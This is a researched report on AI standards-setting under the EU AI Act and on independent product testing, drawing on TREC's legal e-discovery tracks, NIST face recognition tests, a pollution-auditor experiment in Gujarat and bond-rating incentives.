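Annex VI describes self-assessment, and Annex VII describes outside assessment. In a self-assessment, the vendor checks that its quality management system meets Article 17 and examines its own technical documents to judge whether the product meets the other requirements. It also confirms that its design process and its plans for monitoring the product after sale match those documents. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. Nobody outside the company has to see a test result before the product goes on sale, but authorities can demand the documents later and fine a vendor up to €15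 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### How the committee reaches agreement

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee for AI standards, JTC 21, in June 2021. Its voting members are national standards bodies, and CEN and CENELEC have members in 34 countries. A company joins one of these bodies, usually for a fee, and asks to take part in its AI committee. The national committee agrees on a position, which the country's delegation presents at the European meetings.

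The standards are drafted by working groups, whose experts speak for themselves and their employers, not for their countries. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part for years, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a draft often starts with an empty page and an open call for text. Companies that already have an internal policy can submit it and set the terms of the discussion.

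A finished draft goes to a public enquiry, where anyone can comment through a national body. The national bodies then hold a formal vote. According to Longterm Wiki, the standards bodies decided in October 2025 that urgent AI standards could skip the formal vote if the enquiry vote was positive.

A multinational can join the national body of every country where it has an office. One anonymous expert described a meeting where people from seven countries voiced similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Camille Dornier, formerly of the European consumer organisation BEUC, also saw experts from different countries defend each other's comments on behalf of one company. A committee that looks for consensus among countries may mistake this for broad agreement.

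Corporate Europe Observatory also found that Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations. They have to present the position their national committee agreed on, not Microsoft's, but they have more opportunity than most to influence that position.

### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of participants. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, searched online for people who said they were involved in JTC 21, often on LinkedIn, and found 143. The last row of the table covers everyone outside the group's four categories.

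| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

It finds that corporations and consultancies together make up 55% of the members it identified. More than half of the corporate members worked for European companies and nearly a quarter for American ones.

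The sample is incomplete and not random, and people who advertise their work on LinkedIn may differ from those who don't. In January 2025, the Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that more than 200 experts were registered.

If there were exactly 200, the 55% would fall to 39% if none of the missing 57 came from a corporation or consultancy, and rise to 68% if all of them did.

In the same response, the Commission accepted that industry made up the majority. A year later it cited a survey that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness had launched in March 2025. In that survey, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The results are on an internal platform, and the Commission's reply gives neither the response rate nor a definition of "independent".

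The two counts may not conflict. In Corporate Europe Observatory's table, corporations alone account for 38% of the people, so the 55% figure depends on counting consultants as industry. Some consultants probably speak for large companies, since they don't have to say publicly who pays them, but others may work for small firms or public bodies.

In their reply to the EU's Ombudsman, which the Commission attached to its own answer, CEN and CENELEC did not dispute the head count. They pointed to the public enquiry, a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers, and said they had done more to inform the public than was usual for other standards.

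Corporate Europe Observatory had complained to the Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' employers and make consultants name their clients. The Commission answered that the platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, so its officials can't look up the employers. It also refused to apply its advisory groups' conflict-of-interest rules, because they would exclude AI vendors and their technical knowledge. The need for that knowledge is a good reason to let vendors take part, but it doesn't justify keeping their names secret.

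The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, according to the case record published with the European Commission (2026) reply. Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that she still wanted the process to be more open.

### The cost of taking part

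Head counts also don't show who does the work. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the drafts and at most five write them. The people who write them need an employer who will pay for their time.

Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) said that gathering her members' comments while attending the meetings was a full-time job. Experts typically pay for their own travel and hotels. Someone at another non-profit waited nine months for access to the documents. Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, agreed that large corporations typically have more resources, even when non-profits mobilise everything they can.

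The EU pays four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment in standard-setting. On average, the consumer body ANEC receives €1.37 million a year and the trade union body ETUC €366,000, for all their standards work, not only AI. The Commission says these grants offset most of the costs. The four organisations cannot vote but have some influence. For example, Small Business Standards leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.

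### The first finished standard

That working group produced EN 18286, a quality management standard and the first harmonised standard for the AI Act. It took effect on 14 October 2026, when the Commission published the reference to it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

The standard's history shows that large companies don't always get their way. An expert on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that big technology companies had pushed for JTC 21 to use an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which a Microsoft employee had edited. The Commission found it unsuitable because it covers risks to the organisation, while the Act covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. JTC 21 wrote its own text instead. ANEC contributed from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First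 Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that the standard gives vendors a clearer way to show that they comply with Article 17. The October 2025 draft, part of which appears in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), covers topics such as staff responsibilities, documents, suppliers, product changes and reports of serious incidents. Verification and validation take up only about a page. Because the draft applies to every sector, it could hardly set a required recall score for sepsis software or exam monitoring, and it appears to leave passing scores to the vendor. For testing, Article 17 itself requires only written procedures and a schedule for running them.

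Hallensleben acknowledged that standards bodies tend to focus on process, which makes it harder to enforce an outcome. Shrishak objects that a company can complete every required step to detect bias and still sell a biased product.

Later standards may be stricter about testing. The Commission's checklist for reviewing them calls for reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. The Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found that the level of detail in the technical requirements was one of the main problems.

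### Exam monitoring as an example

Point 3 of Annex III covers software that monitors students and detects prohibited behaviour during tests at educational and vocational institutions. A licensing exam run by a professional body, like California's bar exam, might fall outside that wording.

Suppose a proctoring company tests its software on 40 people it has told to cheat and 400 honest students. The software flags 20 of the cheaters and 40 of the honest students, so its recall is 50% and its false-flag rate is 10%. The company decides that these rates are "appropriate" for a product meant mainly to deter cheating. It records its reasons, follows EN 18286, assesses itself under Annex VI and adds the CE mark.

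Article 15 requires the company to declare the product's accuracy, and the measures it used, in the instructions for use. That goes further than the public draft of the proctoring industry's standards. But the company could choose a flattering measure. Its software sorted 380 of the 440 people correctly, so the company could report an accuracy of 86% instead of a recall of 50%.

A harmonised standard could prevent this by requiring vendors of detection software to report recall and the false-flag rate together.

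### The delay

The remaining standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives most of these dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the first deadline |
| August 2025 | They miss the second |
| July 2026 | The EU postpones the high-risk rules |
| 2 August 2026 | Original start date for the uses in Annex III |
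| October 2026 | The first standard takes effect |
| 2 December 2027 | New start date for the uses in Annex III, including exam monitoring |
| 2 August 2028 | New start date for AI in regulated products |

The Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose models. It refers their developers to the voluntary code of practice, which does not carry a presumption of conformity.

In an open letter in July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* says companies worried about the August 2026 date because standards and guidelines were missing. The Commission then proposed the delay, and Parliament and the member states' governments approved it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the late standards as one reason for the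 delay, along with delays in setting up national authorities and assessment arrangements.

This gives companies on the committee an incentive to work slowly, since delays to the standards can postpone the law. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 alone held up the quality management standard for more than a year, and some people Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suspected that such delays were intentional. They offered no proof, and disagreement among dozens of experts on a new subject could easily cause a delay that long. Uncertainty also hurts the many vendors that want to know what they have to do.

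The new dates may be tight too. *Making digital regulation work* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) estimates that companies need at least 12 months to implement the standards. Kilian runs a company that tests AI, so he benefits when vendors take the standards seriously, but the estimate is plausible for a small firm. The other standards would have had to be ready by the start of December 2026 to give companies 12 months before 2 December 2027. In October, all of them were still in development.

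That month the Commission proposed reforms to cut the average time for writing a European standard from six years to four. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the reforms would also set clearer deadlines, make it easier for smaller firms to take part, and clarify when the Commission can use common specifications instead.

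## Remedies with measured results: public tests and independently paid auditors

Even with faster standards, most vendors of high-risk AI in Europe will still assess their own products. One remedy is for a public agency to run the tests, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has done for document review software and face recognition, using data it controls. Another is to change who chooses and pays the tester. The best evidence on this comes from outside AI, from factory pollution in India and bond ratings in the United States.

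### How the TREC Legal Track worked

In the US government's case against the tobacco company Philip Morris, 25 archivists and lawyers spent six months reading about 200,000 White House emails that a keyword search had flagged. They had no time left to sample the other 19.8 million. *An Uncommon Task* (Delgado, Barocas and Levy, 2022) describes how Jason Baron, then director of litigation at the National Archives, took the problem to NIST's Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which added a legal exercise, the Legal Track, in 2006. Delgado had worked for a document review company and played a small part in its Legal Track entries in 2008 and 2009.

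The main exercise in the TREC Legal Track took its mature form in 2008. *Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track* (Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues) describes the 2009 round, in which every team received the same 569,034 Enron emails and a mock lawsuit with seven requests for documents. A senior lawyer, called the Topic Authority, decided what was relevant to each request. Teams could question that lawyer for up to ten hours, then had to mark every email as relevant or not.

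The TREC organisers sorted the emails by which teams had flagged them. With five teams, there were 32 possible groups, including one for emails that no team had flagged. The organisers drew a sample from each group, so a relevant email could count against the tools even if they had all missed it. Law students, other volunteers and professional reviewers labelled the 49,285 sampled documents, and teams could appeal to the Topic Authority against labels they thought were wrong. Courts later ordered similar samples of discarded documents in individual lawsuits, but the producing party's own lawyer usually labelled those.

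### What the scores revealed

Three commercial teams attempted a request for documents about destroying or keeping evidence:

| Team | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| H5 | 76% | 84% |
| Applied Discovery | 31% | 8% |
| Cleary Gottlieb and Backstop | 20% | 17% |

H5's recall has a wide margin of error, from 59% to 94%, but even the low end is well above the other two companies' recall. A buyer could hardly have learned this from the companies' own tests, which would have used different files and different definitions of relevance.

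Eleven teams, eight of them commercial, made 24 attempts at the seven requests, and only five attempts reached 70% recall. The University of Waterloo made three of the five. A team from the law firm Cleary Gottlieb and Backstop made another, with 77% recall on a request about fantasy football and gambling. The same team found 20% of the documents about destroying evidence, which a buyer could not have known from the first score alone.

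In 2010 the organisers also tested whether teams knew how well they were doing. Each team ranked 685,592 documents and estimated how likely each one was to be relevant. From those estimates, the organisers worked out the recall the team expected if reviewers read only the top 20,000 documents. Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, in *Overview of the TREC 2010 Legal Track*, compare this with the recall they measured, averaged over eight requests. These are four of the 20 entries:

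| Team | Recall the team expected | Recall measured |
|---|---|---|
| Xerox | 51.7% | 49.8% |
| Open Text | 68.8% | 43.9% |
| Democritus University of Thrace | 86.5% | 29.9% |
| Backstop and Cleary Gottlieb | 7.6% | 42.4% |

Thirteen of the 20 expectations were too high and seven were too low. Six were wrong by a factor of more than two. The errors do not look like salesmanship, since the largest overestimate came from a university and the largest underestimates came from a commercial team. Recall is hard to estimate, and a vendor that publishes its own estimate in good faith can still be badly wrong.

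TREC also changed what judges asked for. In 2011 Judge Peck, who approved predictive coding in *Da Silva Moore* a year later, wrote that he cared less about the science inside a vendor's "black box" than about whether it achieved high recall and high precision. Delgado and colleagues credit TREC with teaching lawyers to think in those terms. Nobody seems to have measured whether buyers then chose better software. Many vendors cited TREC's good results for products it had never tested, which suggests that some buyers did not.

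### The ban on advertising

TREC explains in a statement on product testing that it is deliberately not a venue for comparing commercial products. A company may enter a research prototype instead of the software it sells, or weaken one part of its system to study another. Participants also sign an agreement on publishing results, which prohibits advertisements and national press releases. They may mention their scores in marketing literature if the claims are accurate and refer to the full proceedings, but they may not compare themselves with other named teams on individual tests.

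Recommind, whose software the defendant used in *Da Silva Moore*, first entered TREC in 2011. Its marketing material said that "Recommind dominated TREC 2011" and had the best results on all three requests by a wide margin. The plaintiffs' expert attached the material to a court filing, *Declaration of Paul J. Neale in Support of Plaintiffs' Reply* (Neale, 2012), to show that the company's claims were misleading.

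TREC scored entries by F1, which combines recall and precision:

F1 = 2 ÷ (1 ÷ recall + 1 ÷ precision)

F1 is high only if both are high. Recommind's software ranked the documents, and the company then had to say how far down the ranking a reviewer should read. TREC calculated F1 at the cut-off Recommind chose and also a "hypothetical" F1 at the best possible cut-off, which only someone who already had the answers could pick. TREC's *Legal Track results* give both for one of Recommind's entries:

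| Request | F1 at Recommind's cut-off | F1 at the best cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 401 | 52% | 57% |
| 402 | 53% | 72% |
| 403 | 25% | 57% |

Recommind estimated that about 8,100 documents were relevant to request 403, yet it chose to stop after 1,352. About 1,200 were actually relevant. Recommind had found about 26% of them when it stopped, according to the draft results that Neale cites. The software had ranked the documents well, with about 95% of the relevant ones in the first 5,000, but the company misjudged when to stop.

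Each side could therefore choose a figure that suited it. A Recommind representative told the court that the company had scored over 60% on one request, but Neale says that score was hypothetical. Neale took Recommind's average recall of about 35% and predicted that the defendant would miss 65 of every 100 relevant documents. That prediction assumes the defendant would choose when to stop as poorly as Recommind had, although the defendant's protocol included seven rounds of training and a sample of the rejected documents.

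The official report on the 2011 exercise states that TREC barred one participant for advertising invalid comparisons. *TREC Study Finds that Technology Assisted Review is More Cost Effective*, a post on eDiscovery Daily Blog, cites Law Technology News in identifying the participant as Recommind. The post also reports that a different team led on each of the three requests, so Recommind was best on only one, although the ranking depends on the measure. *TREC Document Review Project* (Nelson, 2012) reports that Recommind's marketing chief confirmed TREC had asked the company to stay out in 2012, but said it hadn't decided whether to enter anyway. TREC then cancelled the 2012 exercise, so the ban had little effect on the company beyond bad publicity.

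The advertising rules suit a research conference, where they encourage teams to try things that might fail. But they forbid vendors from making the comparisons that buyers most need. The organizers of a public test of AI products would instead have to test the version on sale, publish the comparison themselves and let vendors quote it in full.

### Vendors inside the exercise

TREC kept the labels out of any single vendor's control, but vendors helped at almost every stage. The coordinators included Bruce Hedin of H5 from 2008 to 2011 and Stephen Tomlinson of Open Text for three years. Clearwell Systems prepared the 2009 emails and also competed. In 2011, four e-discovery companies provided, free of charge, the reviewers who labelled the samples, according to e-Discovery Team's *Analysis of the Official Report on the 2011 TREC Legal Track* (2012), a post on Ralph Losey's blog. Losey was one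 of the defence lawyers in *Da Silva Moore*.

The organisers took some precautions. Hedin had no part in H5's entry, and H5's team discussed TREC with him only through channels open to everyone. Preparing the data doesn't seem to have helped Clearwell much, since its three entries had recall between 49% and 67%. The researchers' roles also overlapped. Maura Grossman, the Topic Authority for the one request that H5 entered, and Gordon Cormack, who worked at Waterloo, published the 2011 article that found H5's and Waterloo's methods better than manual review.

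The appeals gave participants more influence than any of these jobs. In every entry that used them, at least 70% of the appeals succeeded, and teams that appealed more of their disagreements tended to gain more. Some of this was legitimate. Hedin and colleagues point out that a team that understood the Topic Authority's views well would both score well at first and know which labels to challenge. Appeals also exposed one labeller who had marked 64% of a batch relevant, against an average of 9% in the other batches, perhaps by judging the emails against all seven requests at once. The organisers discarded that batch.

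A team has no reason to appeal against a mistake in its favour. The second look that Relativity's staff recommend for generative AI reviews has the same weakness. TREC's version was safer because a rival working on the same request could challenge the mistake and an outside lawyer made the final decision. It still depended on somebody appealing. Hardly anyone appealed on one request, and Hedin and colleagues warn readers not to draw conclusions from that request's scores.

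### Why it ended

TREC announced in 2012 that the Legal Track would not run that year because the organisers could not prepare the requests and ground truth for a new set of emails in time. They hoped to run similar experiments later, but the track never returned under that name, apparently without public explanation. The work was heavy and mostly unpaid, and Delgado and colleagues conclude that most communities could not sustain such work without proper incentives and resources.

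Vendors had little reason to rescue it. In 2012, e-Discovery Team proposed an open contest between review methods, estimated that it would cost a million dollars or more, and predicted that most vendors would be unwilling to enter because they could lose.

TREC ran a related exercise in 2015 and 2016, the Total Recall Track, which included a promising way to test software on confidential data. Teams packed their software into a virtual machine, a self-contained copy of a computer system, and the organisers ran it on an isolated network with data that the teams never saw. In 2016 that data included 2.1 million emails from the offices of two Illinois governors. The teams received only summary scores, and the organisers could not easily reverse-engineer the software. Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest (2017), in *TREC 2016 Total Recall Track Overview*, report that two universities entered this closed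 part of the exercise. Two commercial teams entered the open part that year, but neither entered the closed part.

No entry consistently beat a free baseline program in either year. Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest report in *Automatic and Semi-Automatic Document Selection for Technology-Assisted Review* that when each method had selected as many documents as there were relevant ones, the baseline had found 71% of the relevant ones, compared with 67% and 51% for the two entries that combined software with human judgement. The result was awkward for companies that charge for such software, but it suited the people who ran the test. NIST's *Proceedings* disclose that Cormack and Grossman were coordinators of the track and had built the baseline, which uses the kind of active learning they had trademarked.

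The organisers had also used searching and machine learning to choose which documents the assessors would label. If that process missed the same documents as the baseline, the baseline would look better than it was. To check, the organisers had three more assessors label 50 documents for each of 34 requests. By the original labels, the baseline and its close relatives had found about 95% of the relevant documents by the point where they would have stopped. By any one new assessor's labels, the best results were only about 70%. Public testers can therefore overstate performance too, but these testers published the figures that show it.

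### Face recognition: software in, scores out

NIST's face recognition tests have lasted much longer. A developer sends in its software, and NIST runs it on its own computers against photographs the developer never sees. Any developer in the world can enter for free. NIST publishes each developer's error rates by name, but it doesn't set a passing score or certify products.

Face recognition software calculates how similar two photographs are and reports a match if the similarity is above a threshold. A false positive is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two pictures of the same person. In one-to-one matching, used to unlock phones or check passports, a false positive could let an impostor in. In a police search of a large database, a false positive could lead to the arrest of an innocent person.

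Face recognition vendors usually quoted one overall error rate and did not publish how it differed between demographic groups. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3: Demographic Effects* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs of 8.5 million people. The photographs came from US government sources, including police mugshots, visa applications and border crossings. In one-to-one matching, many algorithms had false positive rates 10 to 100 times higher for some groups than for others. Rates were often highest for West and East African and East Asian faces and lowest for Eastern European ones. At the upper end, an algorithm that wrongly accepted one impostor in 10,000 in one group would accept one in 100 in another at the same threshold.

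False negatives varied much less between groups than false positives did. The differences also depended on the developer. Several algorithms from China did not have high false positive rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the training photographs matter, although NIST did not test the cause. Some of the most accurate search algorithms had no detectable difference in false positives between groups. Buyers could use the results to choose a better product, and vendors could no longer claim that the problem was unavoidable.

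NIST's evidence is far stronger than what outsiders have been able to gather on exam proctoring software, because NIST already had official records of whose face was in each picture.

In 2018, NIST reported that the best face recognition algorithms failed to find the right person in 0.2% of searches of a large database, down from 4% in 2014. Little of that improvement can be attributed to the test, because developers switched to deep neural networks in those years. Published rankings may have pushed vendors to switch sooner, but there is no comparison group of unranked vendors to check this against.

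In 2023 NIST split the programme into the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, which covers identification, and a separate evaluation for tasks such as estimating age. Both were still accepting software and publishing results in 2025.

The tests have gaps. They are voluntary, and Amazon did not submit its Rekognition software for the 2019 study, saying a cloud service did not fit NIST's format. Developers can also submit a version they don't sell, as at TREC. NIST tests only the matching software, not the camera, the lighting or the police officer who decides what to do with a match.

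Much of this could work for AI products that perform one narrow task. A sepsis model could run on hidden patient records in the same way, if the tester published its definition of sepsis and its cut-off time. A large language model is harder to test with hidden questions, because its developer will rarely hand over a copy and could record any questions the tester sends to its servers.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

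*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that shows what happens to auditors' honesty when someone other than the audited firm pays them. Neither of NIST's programmes provides evidence on this.

Gujarat required factories with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which the factory chose and paid. Researchers sent their own teams to take the same measurements. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the researchers found that 59% did. The auditors therefore identified at most about 12% of the plants that were over the limit. Many of their false readings were just below it.

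The sample consisted of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system for two years and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, whatever the result.
- Technical staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings soon afterwards.
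- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeated ones.

Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the legal limit. The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, which is modest compared with the differences between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which faced the heaviest penalties.

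Plants were assigned to the new system at random, so other differences between the two groups are unlikely to explain the result. Some firms audited plants in both groups during the same period and reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so the new system did not merely attract more honest auditors.

The experiment cannot show how much each part contributed, because every plant in the new system got random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together. The fixed fee was well above the usual market price, which had often been too low to cover a proper set of measurements, so some auditors may have become more accurate because they could now afford to do the work. The accuracy bonus started a year later, so the researchers could compare reports before and after it, but by then auditors also had a year's experience of being checked.

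Copying only the cheapest part would therefore be risky. Without repeat checks, randomly assigned auditors might still invent readings, since that costs less than taking them. If factories kept choosing and paying their auditors, repeat checks might make false reports riskier for the auditor, but a factory could still hire someone more willing to take the risk. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015, after the experiment.

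For AI, a licensing body could collect a flat fee from vendors, choose an auditor at random and have a second laboratory repeat a fifth of the tests. This would go further than splitting jobs between contractors, which the California State Auditor recommended for the bar exam, because it would also change who chooses and pays the auditor. It would also differ from the arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI, which chose their embedded evaluators themselves.

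The Gujarat auditors' job was easier than an AI auditor's in one respect, because the law had already fixed the limits and standard methods existed for measuring smoke and waste water. An AI auditor with no financial ties to the vendor could still produce a flattering result by following the vendor's protocol, so someone other than the vendor would have to write the protocol first.

The reports also went to a regulator that could close a plant, so an honest report could have consequences. Nobody knows whether pollution would have fallen if the regulator had only published them. For most of the AI products in these cases, no authority is prepared to act on an unfavourable audit. Gujarat also had many qualified firms to choose from, whereas only a handful of organisations can test frontier models, so a lottery would often pick the same ones.

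### Who pays for a bond rating

Bond rating agencies are the closest match to an evaluator that works for the company it judges. They grade how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, and investors use the grades to decide what to buy. For decades, investors paid for the grades through subscriptions. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard and Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974.

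The four-year gap created a natural experiment. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, examined 797 corporate bonds issued from 1971 to 1978 and rated by both agencies. Moody's charged issuers throughout those years, so its rating of the same bond served as the comparison. They converted the grades to numbers and compared the gap between the agencies before and after the switch:

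effect of the switch = (S&P − Moody's, after 1974) − (S&P − Moody's, before 1974)

S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P. Once issuers paid, S&P's ratings rose and no longer differed from Moody's. If S&P had raised its ratings only because companies became safer, Moody's should have raised its own ratings too, and the gap would not have changed.

The increase was concentrated where the conflict of interest was strongest, among issuers likely to pay S&P larger fees and lower-quality bonds. A general change in S&P's methods could explain the average increase but would not obviously produce this pattern.

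The study is still weaker than the Gujarat experiment, because S&P chose when to switch and only one agency did. The comparison with Moody's also cannot show which ratings were right, since S&P might have been too harsh before 1974 and more accurate afterwards. So the study is good evidence that payment by the rated company raised ratings, but weaker evidence that it made them less accurate.

An evaluator paid by an AI developer is in much the same position as S&P after 1974, particularly if it hopes for more work from the same client. The study is less relevant to evaluators like METR, which refuse payment but depend on developers for access. No one has measured the effect of that dependence.

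Having investors pay for ratings also has a weakness, because once one investor knows a rating, others can learn it for free, and too few may subscribe. Hospitals would have the same problem with tests of sepsis software, since one hospital could pay for a study and the rest could read the result. This is a good reason to fund the tests from a shared pool or from taxes.

### Objections to public testing

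A hidden test can go out of date, as NIST's face photographs did in early 2020 when people began wearing masks. NIST responded by drawing digital masks on pictures it already had. Even the best existing algorithms failed to match about 5% of the masked faces, and many otherwise capable ones failed on 20% to 50%. Later that year, Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020) tested newer software in *Face Recognition Accuracy with Face Masks Using Post-COVID-19 Algorithms*, and the best had error rates of roughly 2.4% to 5%. Digital masks are a crude substitute for real ones, but they gave NIST a usable answer within months.

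Replacing the test data makes it harder to measure progress. TREC's Legal Track moved from scanned tobacco documents to emails in 2009, and its 2011 organisers warned against comparing that year's scores with earlier ones. A tester that keeps the submitted software can solve this by running old and new versions on the new data. NIST can do this with face recognition, but TREC mostly received lists of documents rather than the tools that produced them.

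Vendors may also tune their products to any test that stays the same. Hiding the data prevents them from memorising answers, but a vendor that could submit a hundred versions would still learn which changes raise its score. NIST therefore limits how often a developer can submit. A tester could also hold back a second set of data and use it only occasionally, to check whether products score as well on it.

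Tuning software to a test is sometimes harmless. A company that gets better at matching millions of real visa photographs has probably built better software for checking visas. Tuning becomes a problem when the test differs from the job, as when document review vendors demonstrate their products on the Enron emails. TREC's lawyers made such tuning harder by writing new mock lawsuits each year.

Funding is the more serious objection. The Legal Track relied on volunteers and donated labour, and it stopped when the next round needed more preparation than they could manage. The face recognition tests have survived at least partly because other US agencies use the technology, want to know which products work and already hold the photographs. Health AI tests could get similar government support, since the government runs hospitals for veterans and pays for treatment through Medicare. A similar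 backer is harder to find for tests of document review or exam proctoring, though a small levy on vendors could help pay for a shared test if somebody else controlled the money.

Public bodies also need access to the products. NIST could not make Amazon submit its software, and the companies in the Total Recall Track stayed out of the closed test even though that test protected their code. A vendor that expects a poor score has good reason not to take part, so voluntary rankings probably make a market look better than it is. Buyers can change this without a new law by refusing to consider products without a public score. A government department or a large hospital group could do this in its next contract, but a single university choosing exam software probably couldn't.
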